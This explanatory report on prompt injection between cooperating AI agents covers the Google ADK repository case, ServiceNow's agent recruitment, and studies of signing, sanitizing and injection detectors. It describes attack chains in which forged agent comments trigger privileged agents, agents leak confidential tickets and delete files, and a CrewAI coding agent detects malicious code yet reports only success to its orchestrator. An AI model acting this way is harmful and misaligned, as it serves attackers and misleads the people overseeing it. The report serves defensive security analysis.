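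Lisichkin couldn't see what the cloud key gave access to either. Google later said the key belonged to a project it used only for managing GitHub. That suggests limited damage, but Google did not publish a full list of the key's permissions.

OECD's *AI Agent-to-Agent Attack Exposes Security Flaws in Google's ADK for Python* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a public database, classifies the case as an incident rather than a hazard, on the grounds that the attack paths demonstrated actual harm. This goes beyond the evidence, since Lisichkin recorded other people's injection attempts in the repository but reports no stolen credentials or altered code from any of them.

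### Why Google paid no reward

Google accepted both reports, but on July 9 it decided that the first did not qualify for a financial reward. It agreed that Lisichkin had shown how to steal a token and tamper with a pull request, but a maintainer would still have had to merge the malicious code, because the repository did not merge anything automatically after a bot's review. Google's program does not pay for software supply-chain attacks that depend on deceiving a person. Google gave Lisichkin an honorable mention instead.

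This is reasonable as a rule about payments, but it probably understates the risk. A maintainer is a safeguard only if they have reliable information, and the attack forges the comments, labels and approvals a busy maintainer would look at. Google made a better argument in its assessment of the second report. Code from the repository had to go through another import and review inside the company before reaching Google's codebase. An outsider couldn't see that step, and a forged approval on GitHub would not have bypassed it. Lisichkin also credits human review and Google's other controls with keeping the repository safe. When Pillar published its account, Google had not yet decided on a reward for the second report.

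By June 9, four days after the second report, Google had deleted the script behind the analysis and repair agents. A maintainer told adilburaksen on June 17 that Google had removed the whole system intentionally and that it "isn't coming back", so there was nothing left to patch. Google also said it had hardened the repository against the first attack, but did not list the changes in its reply to Lisichkin.

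### Whether this was the first such case

Pillar's post calls this the first practical, real-world case of one agent exploiting another in a production system. *I'll just call you*, Lisichkin's poster abstract for the DEF CON 34 security conference, calls it only "one of the first documented" paths of this kind toward a supply-chain attack. The second claim is easier to defend because a security company had described a similar attack nine months earlier.

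That company was AppOmni, whose researcher Aaron Costello studied Now Assist, a set of agents sold by the business software company ServiceNow. These agents can find and recruit one another when they can't finish a task alone. Costello created a user who could open support tickets but not read other people's, and used that account to plant instructions in a ticket. When an administrator had an agent process the ticket, the agent recruited a more powerful one, which copied the text of a confidential ticket into the attacker's ticket. The agents ran with the privileges of the administrator who had started them. In other tests, Costello got them to make a malicious user an administrator. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout.

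ServiceNow told Costello that the agents were working as intended, and it updated its documentation. Costello told The Hacker News (2025) that the discovery was alarming because "it isn't a bug in the AI". By default, ServiceNow put agents on the same channel into one team and let them discover each other, often without the customer realizing it.

So Pillar was not the first to turn one agent against another in a commercial product. Costello set up the agents for the test, whereas Google was already running its agents on a live repository when Lisichkin found them. Pillar's case is therefore better evidence that real organizations build systems with this flaw, but not much better evidence that the attack works in production, because Lisichkin tested the link between the agents in a lab copy. Both companies also sell products that they say protect against such attacks, so they benefit from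 the publicity of claiming a first.

AppOmni calls its ServiceNow attack second-order prompt injection, and the attack closely resembles the second-order SQL injection in Admidio. The Google case has an extra step, in which the triage agent wrote a new comment under a trusted name. GitHub stored that comment, and the dispatcher later used it. A developer who marked every outsider's text as untrusted would have marked the pull request but not the comment. To be safe, the developer would also have to mark everything an agent writes after it has read untrusted text.

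### Which defense would have worked

A filter on the triage agent's comments could have stopped the first attack, because the dispatcher was conventional software that looked for fixed opening words. Messages between agents rarely have a grammar that a filter could use. The comment to ryanaiagent began with a heading identifying it as a response from the triage agent. If code outside the model had added that heading to every comment, no comment could have begun with a command. This would have been a simple form of contextual escaping, since the developer knew how the dispatcher would read the text.

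A filter that removed only mentions of the Gemini agent, though, would have missed the different command that started the repair agent. Even a filter that caught every command in the comment tool would not have stopped the analysis agent from posting them, because it could use adk-bot's token to post by other means.

A separate bot account without collaborator status would have been a stronger defense. The dispatcher already rejected comments from outsiders, so it would have rejected adk-bot's too, regardless of their wording. Lisichkin recommends giving each agent its own account with narrow permissions, which is close to the rule David C relays about dropping a model's privileges. That rule was too strict for the payments agent in the invoice example, but it would have caused Google few problems here, because a triage agent doesn't need to command other agents. Signing the comment would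 not have helped, because a signature would have confirmed only that adk-bot posted it, which was true.

Google could also have replaced the comment with a trigger that generated text can't produce. Lisichkin advises that an agent should never be able to start a more privileged one without passing a control that prompt injection cannot forge. A label would not have been enough, since the triage agent could add labels. A button for maintainers would have worked only if no agent had credentials to press it. ADK 2.0 lets developers use ordinary code instead of a model to choose the next step, but that alone would not have helped, because the repository's dispatcher was already ordinary code. It failed because a model could write the text that the dispatcher acted on.

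The repair agent would have been unsafe even with a new identity or a new trigger, because it fetched the issue's title, description and comments, all of which outsiders could write. A maintainer who asked it in good faith to fix a malicious issue would have given the attacker's text to an agent with valuable credentials. The analysis agent was even more exposed because it ran automatically on outsiders' issues, with adk-bot's token and cloud credentials on its server.

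For those two agents, Google would have had to keep the credentials out of reach or stop the agents from reading public text. Two weeks after Pillar's disclosure, Google published advice on securing agents built with the same toolkit, using a refund-issuing agent as the example. Google told developers not to rely on "soft system prompts" and to run agents in a sandbox, an environment that restricts what a program can reach. A sandbox could have blocked the commands and file access that adilburaksen and Lisichkin worried about. It would not have protected a token the agent needed for its normal work, so that token would also have needed much narrower permissions.

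## Signing and sanitizing messages in a six-agent test system

Google's dispatcher checked which account had posted a comment, but not where the wording had come from. A common proposal is to have the sender sign every message between agents and a sanitizer inspect it before delivery. Researchers tried this in 2026 on a test system of six agents. Attacks succeeded 31.2 percent of the time when only system prompts protected the agents, and 4.2 percent after the researchers added four defenses. *Signed but Not Safe* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) lists the experiment among earlier work on signing.

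### Fourteen ways in

The researchers modeled the system on ones that companies run. They listed 14 attack vectors, meaning routes by which hostile text could reach an agent, in four groups:

- Three went through the user's own input.
- Four went through tool results, as the thief's sentence does in the invoice example.
- Four went through messages between agents.
- Three manipulated the orchestrator, so that the effects cascaded to the agents below it.

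In the baseline, the only restriction on each agent was setup text describing what it was allowed to do. Four of the six agents still overstepped their roles in at least one way. Injection through tool results worked in 43 percent of attempts.

| Defense | What it does | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| Signing with provenance | Each agent signs its messages, and a record of their sources travels with them | Injection through messages fell from 31 to 2.8 percent |
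| Boundary sanitizer | Inspects text before it passes into or out of an agent | Injection through tool results fell from 43 to 9.5 percent |
| Tools restricted by role | Each agent can call only the tools its job requires | No attack gained extra privileges |
| Anomaly detection | Watches for unusual patterns of messages | Caught 84 percent of cascading attacks |

The sanitizer made three checks. A schema check confirmed that a message had the expected fields and value types, a classifier checked whether the text contained an instruction, and a length limit restricted how much text an attacker could include. The reader agent's summary of the doctored invoice could well pass all three, because it is short, an account number is expected in it, and it makes a statement about a supplier without giving an instruction.

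Anomaly detection monitors message traffic rather than wording. It might flag a reader agent that suddenly wrote directly to the payments agent. In the invoice example, though, every message follows its usual route.

Only the restriction on tools, a deterministic safeguard of the kind David C recommends, stopped its target completely.

### How much the percentages can bear

An attacker can usually try again, so the overall chance of success can be higher than the 4.2 percent rate for a single attempt. If each attempt had an independent 4.2 percent chance, 17 attempts would give better than even odds of at least one success. At the 9.5 percent rate for tool results, seven would be enough. A thief with access to a supplier's mailbox could make those attempts by sending seven invoices. Real attempts aren't independent, because the same text may keep failing for the same reason, while an attacker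 who revises it may do better each time.

Small rates are also hard to measure precisely. Three successes in 100 attempts are consistent with a true rate anywhere from under 1 percent to over 8 percent, so a figure such as 2.8 percent is much more reliable after thousands of attempts than after a hundred.

Whether the attacks were static or adaptive matters even more, though not equally for all four defenses. An adaptive attacker can reword a message to get past a classifier, and can imitate normal traffic if they know what it looks like, but rewording can't forge a signature or add a tool to an agent's list. If the attacks were static, 9.5 percent probably underestimates what a determined attacker could achieve.

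### What a signature proves

To sign a message, an agent's software computes a short code from the message and a private key. The receiver's software checks the code with the matching public key. If someone has changed a single character or used a different key, the check fails. The keys can stay in ordinary software, so the model never sees them and injected text cannot make it reveal them.

Signing messages stops an outsider from posing as the orchestrator or rewriting an order on its way to the payments agent. According to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026), it does not protect against messages from a compromised agent, because the signer may be malicious.

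The attack in the invoice example doesn't need a malicious signer. The reader agent's software signs the summary with the new account number in it, the orchestrator's software verifies that signature and signs the payment order, and the payments agent receives an authentic, unaltered order to pay the thief. Signatures protect messages only in transit between agents, so they can't prevent an agent from turning untrusted input into a trusted message. Signing could even weaken security if developers relaxed their other checks on signed messages.

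Injection through messages fell by 91 percent in the six-agent test, perhaps because most of those attacks relied on forged or altered messages, which signing is designed to stop. The provenance record may also have contributed much of the reduction. In the invoice system, though, such a record would show an outside document behind every legitimate order too, so it could not by itself identify the thief's order.

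### Hostile text that arrives before the signature

Chen and colleagues tested this weakness directly. In their synthetic tasks, a user's request contains mandatory requirements for a set of numerical settings, mixed with preferences and background text. Only the orchestrator reads the request. It briefs two worker agents, and a merger agent combines their proposals into a final decision.

In the signed version, the orchestrator also writes a manifest. For each requirement, the manifest contains an exact quotation from the request and a rule that a program can check. Ordinary code then does the following:

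1. It removes any item whose quotation does not appear in the request.
2. It signs the manifest.
3. It checks the signature when the manifest arrives.
4. It checks the final decision against every rule.
5. If the decision breaks a rule, it allows one attempt at repair and then refuses to act.

With Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba, signed manifests cut the share of decisions that broke a requirement under attack from 69.4 to 9.0 percent. Signing itself mattered most when the attacker rewrote a requirement in transit. In that case, 79.2 percent of runs with unsigned manifests led to a violation, compared with none of the runs with signed manifests.

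The program that checked the decisions also outperformed a language model given the same job, catching 78.7 percent of the bad decisions on identical runs, compared with 59.0 percent for the model. It missed the rest because the manifest was wrong. When the team supplied a perfect manifest, no violations remained.

The team then added one hostile line to what the orchestrator read before the code signed anything. The share of runs that ended in a violation rose for all three main models:

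| Model | Without the hostile line | With the hostile line |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 14.6% | 37.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 11.1% | 63.9% |
| gemma-4-12b | 16.7% | 97.2% |

In every violation under this attack, the manifest was already corrupt when the code signed it. The same was true in a smaller, exploratory test with a cheap commercial model from OpenAI. These are all small or low-cost models, and a stronger one might extract requirements more reliably. Keeping the hostile line out would still depend on the model's judgment rather than on the signature.

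Chen and colleagues also tried checking the manifest before signing. The checks blocked every violation from the injected line, but the team had derived the checks' word lists from the attack's fixed templates. Even with that advantage, the checks also blocked 45.8 percent of harmless requests with Qwen3-8B, 11.1 percent with gpt-oss-20b and 22.2 percent with gemma-4-12b. Many of those requests would presumably have failed anyway, since the share of harmless requests that ended in a correct decision fell by at most 8.3 percentage points.

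The manifest suggests a better use of signatures in the invoice system. If the employee had written that the company pays only into accounts already on file, the orchestrator could put that requirement in a manifest before any agent opened an invoice, so the thief's sentence would arrive too late to change it. Code could then compare the account number in the payment order with the company's records and block the transfer, however businesslike the reader agent's summary was. But the employee in the example asked only for this week's invoices to go out, so there would be no such requirement for a signature to protect.

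### A deputy with valid credentials

In *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, Leong (2026) found a similar limit with file deletions. Leong built a reference monitor, a program outside the model that checks records before the agent reads them and tool calls before they run. A token specifies which files a request may affect.

The monitor rejected all 750 records that were forged, altered, unsigned or replayed. A replayed record is a genuine one that an attacker sends again, so its signature is valid and the monitor has to detect that the record isn't new. Across 1,350 trials, no file outside a token's scope was deleted, despite 83 attempts. In 34 of those attempts, a file-system link disguised the file's true location, so checking only the text of the path would not have caught them.

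These checks follow fixed rules, so Leong treats the perfect scores as evidence that the software works as designed, not as a measure of how well it resists adaptive attackers. A separate set of 473 attacks exposed one implementation flaw, which Leong patched.

The monitor helped much less when the request came from a deputy with a valid token. In 31 of 42 such trials, the agent deleted files that the token covered, though the token still limited the damage to those files.

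In another test, Leong replaced all unsigned content with a notice before the model could read it. Across 37 models and four scenarios, the average rate of unwanted deletions fell from 45.2 to 2.5 percent. This simplest form of sanitizing suits an agent that needs nothing from outsiders, but a company has to read its suppliers' invoices to pay them. If the reader agent read the invoices and signed a summary, the thief's account number would pass as signed content.

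An attacker may not need to claim authority either. In one of Leong's tests, a casual message asked for files to be deleted, giving a reason but claiming no special rank, and all ten model endpoints complied.

### Honest agents that pass on an attack

In *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025) measured how often hostile text travels through agents that the attacker does not control. They tested AutoGen, Crew AI and MetaGPT, three open-source toolkits for building agent teams. In the main attack, a user asked the team to look at a web page, and the attacker tried to make the team run a program that handed over control of the user's computer.

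The hostile text looked like an error report, and the agent that opened the page passed it on as one. The orchestrator, whose job includes working around errors, then assigned the next step to an agent that could run code. Triedman and colleagues distinguish the data that agents produce from the metadata that coordinates them, such as progress reports and error messages. The attack was a form of boundary laundering because it turned data into metadata.

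The team ran 60 trials for most pairings of model and orchestrator. They report average success rates of 45 to 64 percent, depending on the orchestrator. A plain average of their figures for individual models gives a higher range, just under 50 to just over 75 percent. Results also varied widely between models. In MetaGPT, the attack succeeded 90 percent of the time with GPT-4o and 2 percent with Gemini 1.5 Flash. Three standard injection texts from earlier research almost never worked on the same systems.

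Newer models have replaced all of those in the experiment, so the rates are out of date, but the mechanism doesn't depend on an easily deceived model. In several Crew AI runs, the coding agent recognized the program as malicious and wrote warnings into the code, but reported only success to the orchestrator, which then ordered the coding agent to run the program. Signing would not have caught the omission, because the signature on that report would have been valid.

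### The October reports of infection through MCP

News coverage in October 2026 claimed that agents had learned to infect one another through trusted links that use the Model Context Protocol, a claim that goes back to Syed Anas Mohiuddin, an independent researcher. *Protocol Pivoting* (2026), a preprint from May, named the idea and described three scenarios. A month later, *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems* (Syed, 2026) described a chain in which an injected instruction makes an agent call an internal tool. The agent then delegates a task over A2A to another agent, which inherits the first agent's trust and deals with an outside service under its identity.

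That document is an Internet-Draft, a working paper that anyone can submit to the body that develops internet standards. Syed presents the chain for further analysis and reports no measurements of it.

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw* that five organizations had fixed a flaw Mohiuddin found in their MCP servers, the programs that give agents access to tools. The servers fetched addresses supplied by an agent without checking where they led, so anyone who could steer the agent could reach systems inside the organization's network. This is another confused deputy, but the event was narrower than the headlines suggested, because it involved one agent and one server and nothing spread between agents. An attack that does spread between agents is plausible, since Lisichkin, and Triedman and colleagues, each showed an agent giving an attacker's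 words its own authority. The October news adds no evidence that this has happened over MCP.

### Spreading without a message

Hostile text can also reach a second agent without the first sending it a message. In *When Prompts Control Robots*, Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi (2026) ran 252 trials using GPT-4o-mini, in which simulated robots in a kitchen were supposed to put food in the fridge. By default, a single call to the model chose every robot's next action, and the prompt for that call contained what each robot had observed.

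The team planted a false safety notice in the observations of the first robot, Alice, to get a mug and an egg broken. The second robot, Bob, had clean observations but still carried out at least one hostile action in each of five runs. When the team repeated the condition, Bob did so in three of five runs. Planting the notice in Bob's observations never affected Alice.

Nagaraja and colleagues attribute this difference to prompt order, arguing that the model has already chosen Alice's action by the time it reads Bob's text. That is hard to reconcile with a single call, because the model reads the whole prompt before it writes any action. The difference may instead reflect the model's tendency, seen in their data, to give the breaking job to Bob even when both robots had seen the notice.

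Signing would not have helped here, since no messages passed between the robots. When each robot had its own call to the model, Bob performed no hostile actions in five runs. Five runs are very few, but Bob had performed hostile actions in eight of the ten runs in the two earlier sets, so the difference is unlikely to be chance.

The separation was incomplete because the robots still shared a memory. The team tried 12 new versions of the notice, and the one that worked presented breaking the egg as a way to protect the food Bob was carrying. Lisichkin had similarly succeeded by making a request look like part of the triage agent's normal work. In five runs with the team's successful notice, the false story entered the shared memory every time and appeared in Bob's stated reasoning four times. Bob broke the egg only once, after finishing the real task.

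These results also complicate anomaly detection. In 13 of 30 runs in which the team attacked a group of robots, the group achieved the attacker's goal and also finished its assigned task, so a monitor that checked only for task completion would have missed the attack. When the notice was in Alice's observations, Bob usually did most of the damage while Alice kept working on the food. A monitor that looked for odd behavior would have flagged Bob, so the attacker could have kept feeding text to Alice.

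## Detectors that look for injected instructions

A detector is a rule or model that checks text before an agent reads it and labels the text as an injection or as harmless. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the detector acts as a gateway in front of the receiving model. It scores one piece of text at a time and either blocks it or forwards it unchanged. It keeps no record of earlier messages and does not monitor what the receiving model does next.

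In the invoice system, a detector could read the invoice before the reader agent does, the summary before the orchestrator does, or the payment order before the payments agent does. The sanitizer in *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (Paul and Nandy, 2026), which reports the six-agent test, includes a detector at every boundary between agents. It added 12 milliseconds per message and wrongly flagged 2.3 percent of harmless text.

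### Keyword lists

The simplest detectors search for fixed phrases or use regular expressions, patterns that each match many similar strings. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) describes a rule layer with 93 regular expressions in seven categories, such as tool abuse and attempts to extract data. Before searching, the software converts look-alike letters to ordinary ones and decodes common encodings. This helps against disguised spelling, but an attacker can still evade the rules by using different words.

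*The Mirror Design Pattern* (2026) tested 75 hand-written patterns. When they flagged something, they were right 99.2 percent of the time, but they caught only 14.1 percent of the attacks. A match is therefore good evidence of an attack, but the lack of one is very weak evidence that a message is safe. These lists are blocklists and have the same weakness as the ones web developers tried.

The main attraction of phrase lists is speed. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) used a list of 3,963 phrases to search more than 1.2 billion web pages for injections, because trained detectors would have required too much computation at that scale.

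### Trained classifiers

Developers build a classifier by training a language model, usually a small one, on texts labeled as injections or as harmless, so that it can estimate the probability that a new text is an attack. The operator picks a threshold and blocks any text that scores above it. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more legitimate messages.

Meta's Prompt Guard 2 is a well-known example, with versions of 22 million and 86 million parameters, far smaller than the models it protects. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) compared two other classifiers that share a base model, one from the security company Protect AI and one from the company deepset. Protect AI's classifier flagged 4.2 percent of harmless texts but caught only 8 percent of indirect injections. Deepset's caught 99.8 percent of attacks but flagged 82.4 percent of harmless texts, which makes it unusable.

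*Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) investigated what these classifiers react to. Biswas set thresholds for Protect AI's classifier and both sizes of Prompt Guard 2 so that each flagged 1 percent of the harmless prompts in a standard collection, then kept the thresholds fixed while changing the type of attack. The classifiers missed between 1 and 97 percent of attacks, depending on the type. A further experiment separately varied whether an instruction sounded harmful and whether it stood alone or inside a document. The scores depended mostly on whether the wording sounded harmful. All three classifiers let through harmless-sounding instructions that took over the model's task.

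An operator might hope to catch the misses by sending borderline cases to a person. To check this, Biswas defined a severity score, the average of 1 − p over the set M of missed attacks:

S = (1/|M|) × Σ (1 − pᵢ), summed over every attack i in M

S was between 0.99 and 1.00 for every classifier and every type of attack. Borderline misses would have put it well below 1, so almost none of the misses were borderline, and a person reviewing uncertain cases would never have seen the attacks that got through.

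The standard measure of whether a classifier's probabilities are reliable can hide attacks that the classifier confidently misses, because it averages over all texts. If there are m such misses among N texts, they add at most m/N to the average error, and this limit shrinks toward zero as harmless traffic grows. On one set of injections, Prompt Guard 2 had an overall error of only 0.06 but an error of 0.91 on the attacks alone.

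### The same sentence in a different task

A larger training set would help detectors with unfamiliar wording, but whether some sentences are harmful depends on the task. "Forward this file to the auditor" is normal if the user asked for an audit but suspicious if they asked for a summary. Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text*, point out that most detectors receive only the untrusted text, not the user's request.

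Their own detector also uses the request and the surrounding document. It relies on an embedding, φ, which turns a text into a list of numbers that roughly represents its meaning. For each sentence sⱼ in a document s that an agent retrieved for a request q, the detector computes two things:

- φ(sⱼ), the embedding of the sentence alone
- φ(q, s) − φ(q, s without sⱼ), the change in the embedding of the request and document together when the sentence is present

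A classifier then uses both to decide whether to delete the sentence. Liu and colleagues trained it on reworded attacks and report that it beat earlier defenses on security, completed tasks, or both, even when attackers reworded their text in response. More training on reworded attacks improved security but reduced the number of tasks the agent completed.

This should work best when the hostile sentence is out of place, such as an order to delete files in a hotel review. It's less promising for the invoice, because invoices normally contain bank details and the thief's sentence also fits the request. The request that the payments agent receives already contains the thief's account number, so a detector would have to compare messages with the employee's original request, which the agents may not pass on.

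OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) says that "AI firewalling" usually misses the most effective real attacks, which now resemble the social engineering that con artists use on people. OpenAI argues that detecting such an attack is as hard as detecting a lie, often without the information needed to check it. In 2025, outside researchers reported an attack that looked like a routine work email. It succeeded against ChatGPT half the time in testing with one user request.

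### When the detector and the agent read differently

Web firewalls failed when they parsed a request differently from the application behind them. Something similar happens with language models, where an agent may receive a web page as HTML, as Markdown (a simpler text format), or as an accessibility tree, the outline that browsers provide for screen readers. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on all three versions of the same pages, after checking that each still contained the injection.

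The format changed which attacks the detectors found. In Markdown, detection of some subtler types, such as text that tries to change the model's role, fell by about 14 to 16 percentage points, while detection of blunt demands to ignore earlier instructions fell by 4. The small model gpt-oss-20b caught 73.7 percent of attacks in its best single format, but 87.7 percent when a flag in any of the three formats counted. A detector should therefore at least read the same version as the agent. Length matters too, because an agent will usually read much further than the first 512 tokens of a text, which is all Biswas gave each classifier.

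Developers can match the format and length, but they can't give a model the web's other safeguard, a fixed grammar that makes two programs interpret a text the same way. Chen, Zhang and colleagues asked 15 models to classify pages and, in a separate test, to carry out tasks on the same pages. In 74 percent of the cases where a model followed an injection, it also correctly flagged the page in the classification test. Claude Sonnet 5 both flagged and followed the injection on about 20 percent of pages, and GPT-5.5 on about 2 percent. Although the detector and the agent were the same model, they treated the text differently because they had different jobs.

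This result also suggests that running a model as a detector before letting it act would prevent many of its mistakes. But GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 wrongly flagged about 19 to 28 percent of harmless pages, and most agents could not finish a long task with that many interruptions.

### Legitimate orders that look like attacks

Agents have to give one another instructions, so a detector can't flag every instruction. For example, a payments agent should receive instructions to send a supplier's payment to a certain account today, but a thief would write the same kind of message.

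Shire and Kim measured a milder version of this problem by testing detectors on harmless text that resembles attacks because it concerns security or contains instructions. One of their detectors had an F1 score above 0.98 on ordinary test data. F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of flags that are correct, and 1 is perfect. But it flagged about a third of the harmless security-related texts they took from public sources.

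Shire and Kim tried every threshold on the three detectors they had trained, but none achieved both an F1 of at least 0.95 and a false-alarm rate of at most 10 percent on those public texts. They then added harmless look-alikes to the training data. This nearly eliminated false alarms on test texts of the kind they had written themselves, but many remained on the public ones. The detectors had apparently learned to recognize the researchers' examples rather than harmless text in general.

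They chose these texts to provoke false alarms, so the one-third figure doesn't predict the rate in normal use. Messages between agents are probably a hard case too, because so many of them are orders, but Paul and Nandy's 2.3 percent shows that a classifier trained for one system can do much better.

### What adaptive attackers did to four detectors

The tests so far have mostly used attacks that nobody had revised to evade the detector. Paul and Nandy also used a fixed set of 50 attack texts for each route, and they warn that adaptive attackers might do better.

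*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) attacked 12 published defenses, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. Four were detectors: Protect AI's, Prompt Guard, PIGuard, and Google's Model Armor. The team tested these in AgentDojo, a simulated environment where an agent handles tasks such as email, travel bookings and team chat while exposed to hostile text meant to redirect it. An automated search revised each attack in response to the results, for up to 800 attempts. Separately, more than 500 people entered a competition with 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes.

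The paper reports that the search succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against Protect AI, Prompt Guard and Model Armor, and 71 percent of the time against PIGuard. These are the rounded results with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent:

| Detector | Success of fixed attacks | Success of adaptive attacks | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 74% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 39% |
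| Prompt Guard | 26% | 94% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 59% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 39% |

PIGuard looked perfect against the fixed attacks and was the most robust of the four against adaptive ones, but the agent completed only about half as many ordinary tasks with it. Prompt Guard barely reduced the number of ordinary tasks the agent completed, but it gave almost no protection.

People did at least as well as the search. Someone succeeded in every challenge, although competitors did not know which defenses were present. In 29 scenarios that both people and the search attempted, people collectively succeeded in all 29 and the search succeeded in 69 percent.

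Nasr and colleagues offer two explanations. First, a detector is a neural network with the usual weaknesses, so an attacker can find text that fools both it and the agent. Second, many successful attacks were not obviously harmful and did not openly try to override the user, so a detector that saw them out of context could not have flagged them without also flagging far more harmless text. They found that combining several detectors did not solve the problem.

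After each attempt, the search had access to the detector's verdict and confidence score, which a thief with a doctored invoice would not have. This difference matters less for detectors that anyone can download, such as Protect AI's and Prompt Guard, because an attacker can run them privately and read the scores.

The agent itself may be the bigger obstacle for an attacker. Hofer and colleagues found that attacks developed on small open models did not transfer to GPT-5. When they developed attacks directly on GPT-5, about 5 percent of attempts worked, and at least one of four independent attempts worked in 30 percent of cases. An attacker may therefore need to develop attacks on the model that the target uses, but for many systems this requires only a paid account.

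### A 2026 detector under the same pressure

All of those detectors and agents are now old. Chen, Zhang and colleagues, most of whom work at or with the AI search company Perplexity, trained a newer detector called BrowseSafe-Guard. They started with a year of web pages that a deployed browser agent had read, and produced 38,675 pairs of pages that are identical except that one page in each pair contains an injection, usually a real one. Training on pairs should stop a detector from taking shortcuts, such as learning that attacks tend to appear on certain kinds of sites.

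For each pair, training penalizes the detector for wrong labels and for failing to score the attacked page above its clean twin by a set margin. The resulting text detector has only 0.8 billion parameters, but it had a higher F1 than every large model the team tested, including GPT-6 Astra. It cost about 18 cents per 1,000 pages, compared with roughly 19 to 181 dollars for the large commercial models.

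The team then used BrowseSafe-Guard to protect an agent running on Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. If the detector flagged a page, the agent received a notice instead. An automated attacker had up to 64 attempts at each of 1,024 tasks and could revise its text after each failure.

| | Without the detector | With the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Original attack succeeds | 4.0% | 1.4% |
| Success within 8 attempts | 78.9% | 60.4% |
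| Success within 64 attempts | 93.6% | 84.2% |
| Ordinary tasks completed | 97.9% | 91.2% |

BrowseSafe-Guard mostly delayed persistent attackers. It blocked 94.5 percent of the pages with the original injections, so it would look almost sufficient on a conventional test. But in 848 of the 862 successful attacks on the protected agent, the revised page passed the detector. The other 14 succeeded even though the detector blocked the page, for instance because the attacker only wanted to disrupt the task.

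The choice of agent made a larger difference than the detector. With no detector, attacks on Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded within 64 attempts on 30.7 percent of the same tasks. Among the tasks where the attacker needed the agent to change something, such as a file or a setting, the rate was only 7.9 percent, which is still too high for an agent that can move money.

One kind of filter, ordinary code that checks a model's answers before delivery, has held up against an adaptive attacker, but its task was easier than detecting injected instructions. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine setups with more than 20,000 attacks that tried to extract secrets from a model. Every setup that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The filter leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks, presumably because the developers could tell it exactly which secrets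 to look for. Developers can't give an injection detector a similar list, because it would have to include every sentence that might mislead an agent.

### A thousand false alarms a day

False alarms are a bigger problem than the percentages suggest, because hostile messages are rare in most systems. Suppose a company's agents exchange 100,000 messages a day, 10 of them hostile, and a detector catches 95 percent of attacks and wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless messages. These are invented figures for a worked example:

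- False alarms: 99,990 × 0.01 ≈ 1,000 a day
- True alarms: 10 × 0.95 = 9.5 a day

Fewer than one alarm in 100 is real. At two minutes each, checking the alarms takes about 34 hours of staff time every day. For even half the alarms to be real, the detector could flag no more than about one harmless message in 10,000.

Automatically blocking flagged messages avoids the need to check them but interrupts the work. If a task involves 20 harmless messages and each has a 1 percent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one interruption is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18 percent. With Paul and Nandy's rate of 2.3 percent and the 15 messages in their typical workflow, it's about 29 percent. Both calculations assume that false alarms are independent. In practice they probably cluster, so some tasks would run without interruption while others, such as anything to do with security, would fail repeatedly.

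The assumed detector is good by current standards. BrowseSafe-Guard has a stricter setting that flags about 1 percent of harmless pages. Its published scores at that setting imply that it catches about 97 percent of attacks in HTML but only about 84 percent in Markdown, a format closer to what agents send one another.

### What a detector is worth

Detectors can still be worth using because they are cheap and leave a record. A small classifier adds milliseconds and a fraction of a cent per message, and developers can add one without changing the agents. Nasr and colleagues themselves consider detectors a useful but limited part of a defense because they block some unsophisticated attacks.

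Crude attacks seem to be common. About 96 percent of the injections in *BrowseSafe++* give their instructions openly, and only about 1 percent are stealthy. The collection probably overstates the share of crude attacks, because attacks that fool detectors are the most likely to be missing from it. Most of its pages came from a production system that had already flagged them with a classifier or a list of regular expressions, and the team kept a page only if other models also judged that it contained an injection. This selection may also inflate the 94.5 percent blocking rate.

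A detector's record of attempted attacks may be its most valuable part. David C advises companies to log a model's inputs, outputs and tool calls, because an attacker will probably need several attempts and the failed ones can give early warning. BrowseSafe-Guard raised the average number of attempts needed from about 10 to 17, counting an attack that never succeeded as 64. If the attacker makes those attempts against the live system, each blocked one may reveal a pattern, such as one supplier's invoices setting off alarms five times in a week. The log helps much less if the attacker has practiced on a private copy.

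Companies can also make false alarms less disruptive by responding with something milder than a block. If an invoice set off an alarm, the reader agent could still summarize it, but the payments agent would wait for an employee to confirm the payment. That would be a reasonable precaution against careless attackers, though the thief's polite sentence would probably never set off the alarm.

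## Marking untrusted text as data, or removing its instructions

A detector only decides whether an agent may read a message. Other defenses change the message, either by marking all outside text so that the model can recognize it as data or by deleting the instructions and passing on the rest. These are the nearest equivalents to escaping on the web, which works because the browser's parser follows the same rules every time. A language model has no such parser, so marking depends on how well the model has learned to treat marked text as data, and deletion depends on how well another model chooses the words to delete.

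### Spotlighting

Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, describe three ways to mark untrusted text. In each, the developer's setup text explains the marking and tells the model not to obey anything in the marked part. Suppose an invoice contains the line "Due 30 June":

| Method | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| Delimiters around the text | `<<Due 30 June>>` |
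| A mark between the words | `Due^30^June` |
| Encoding in base64 | `RHVlIDMwIEp1bmU=` |

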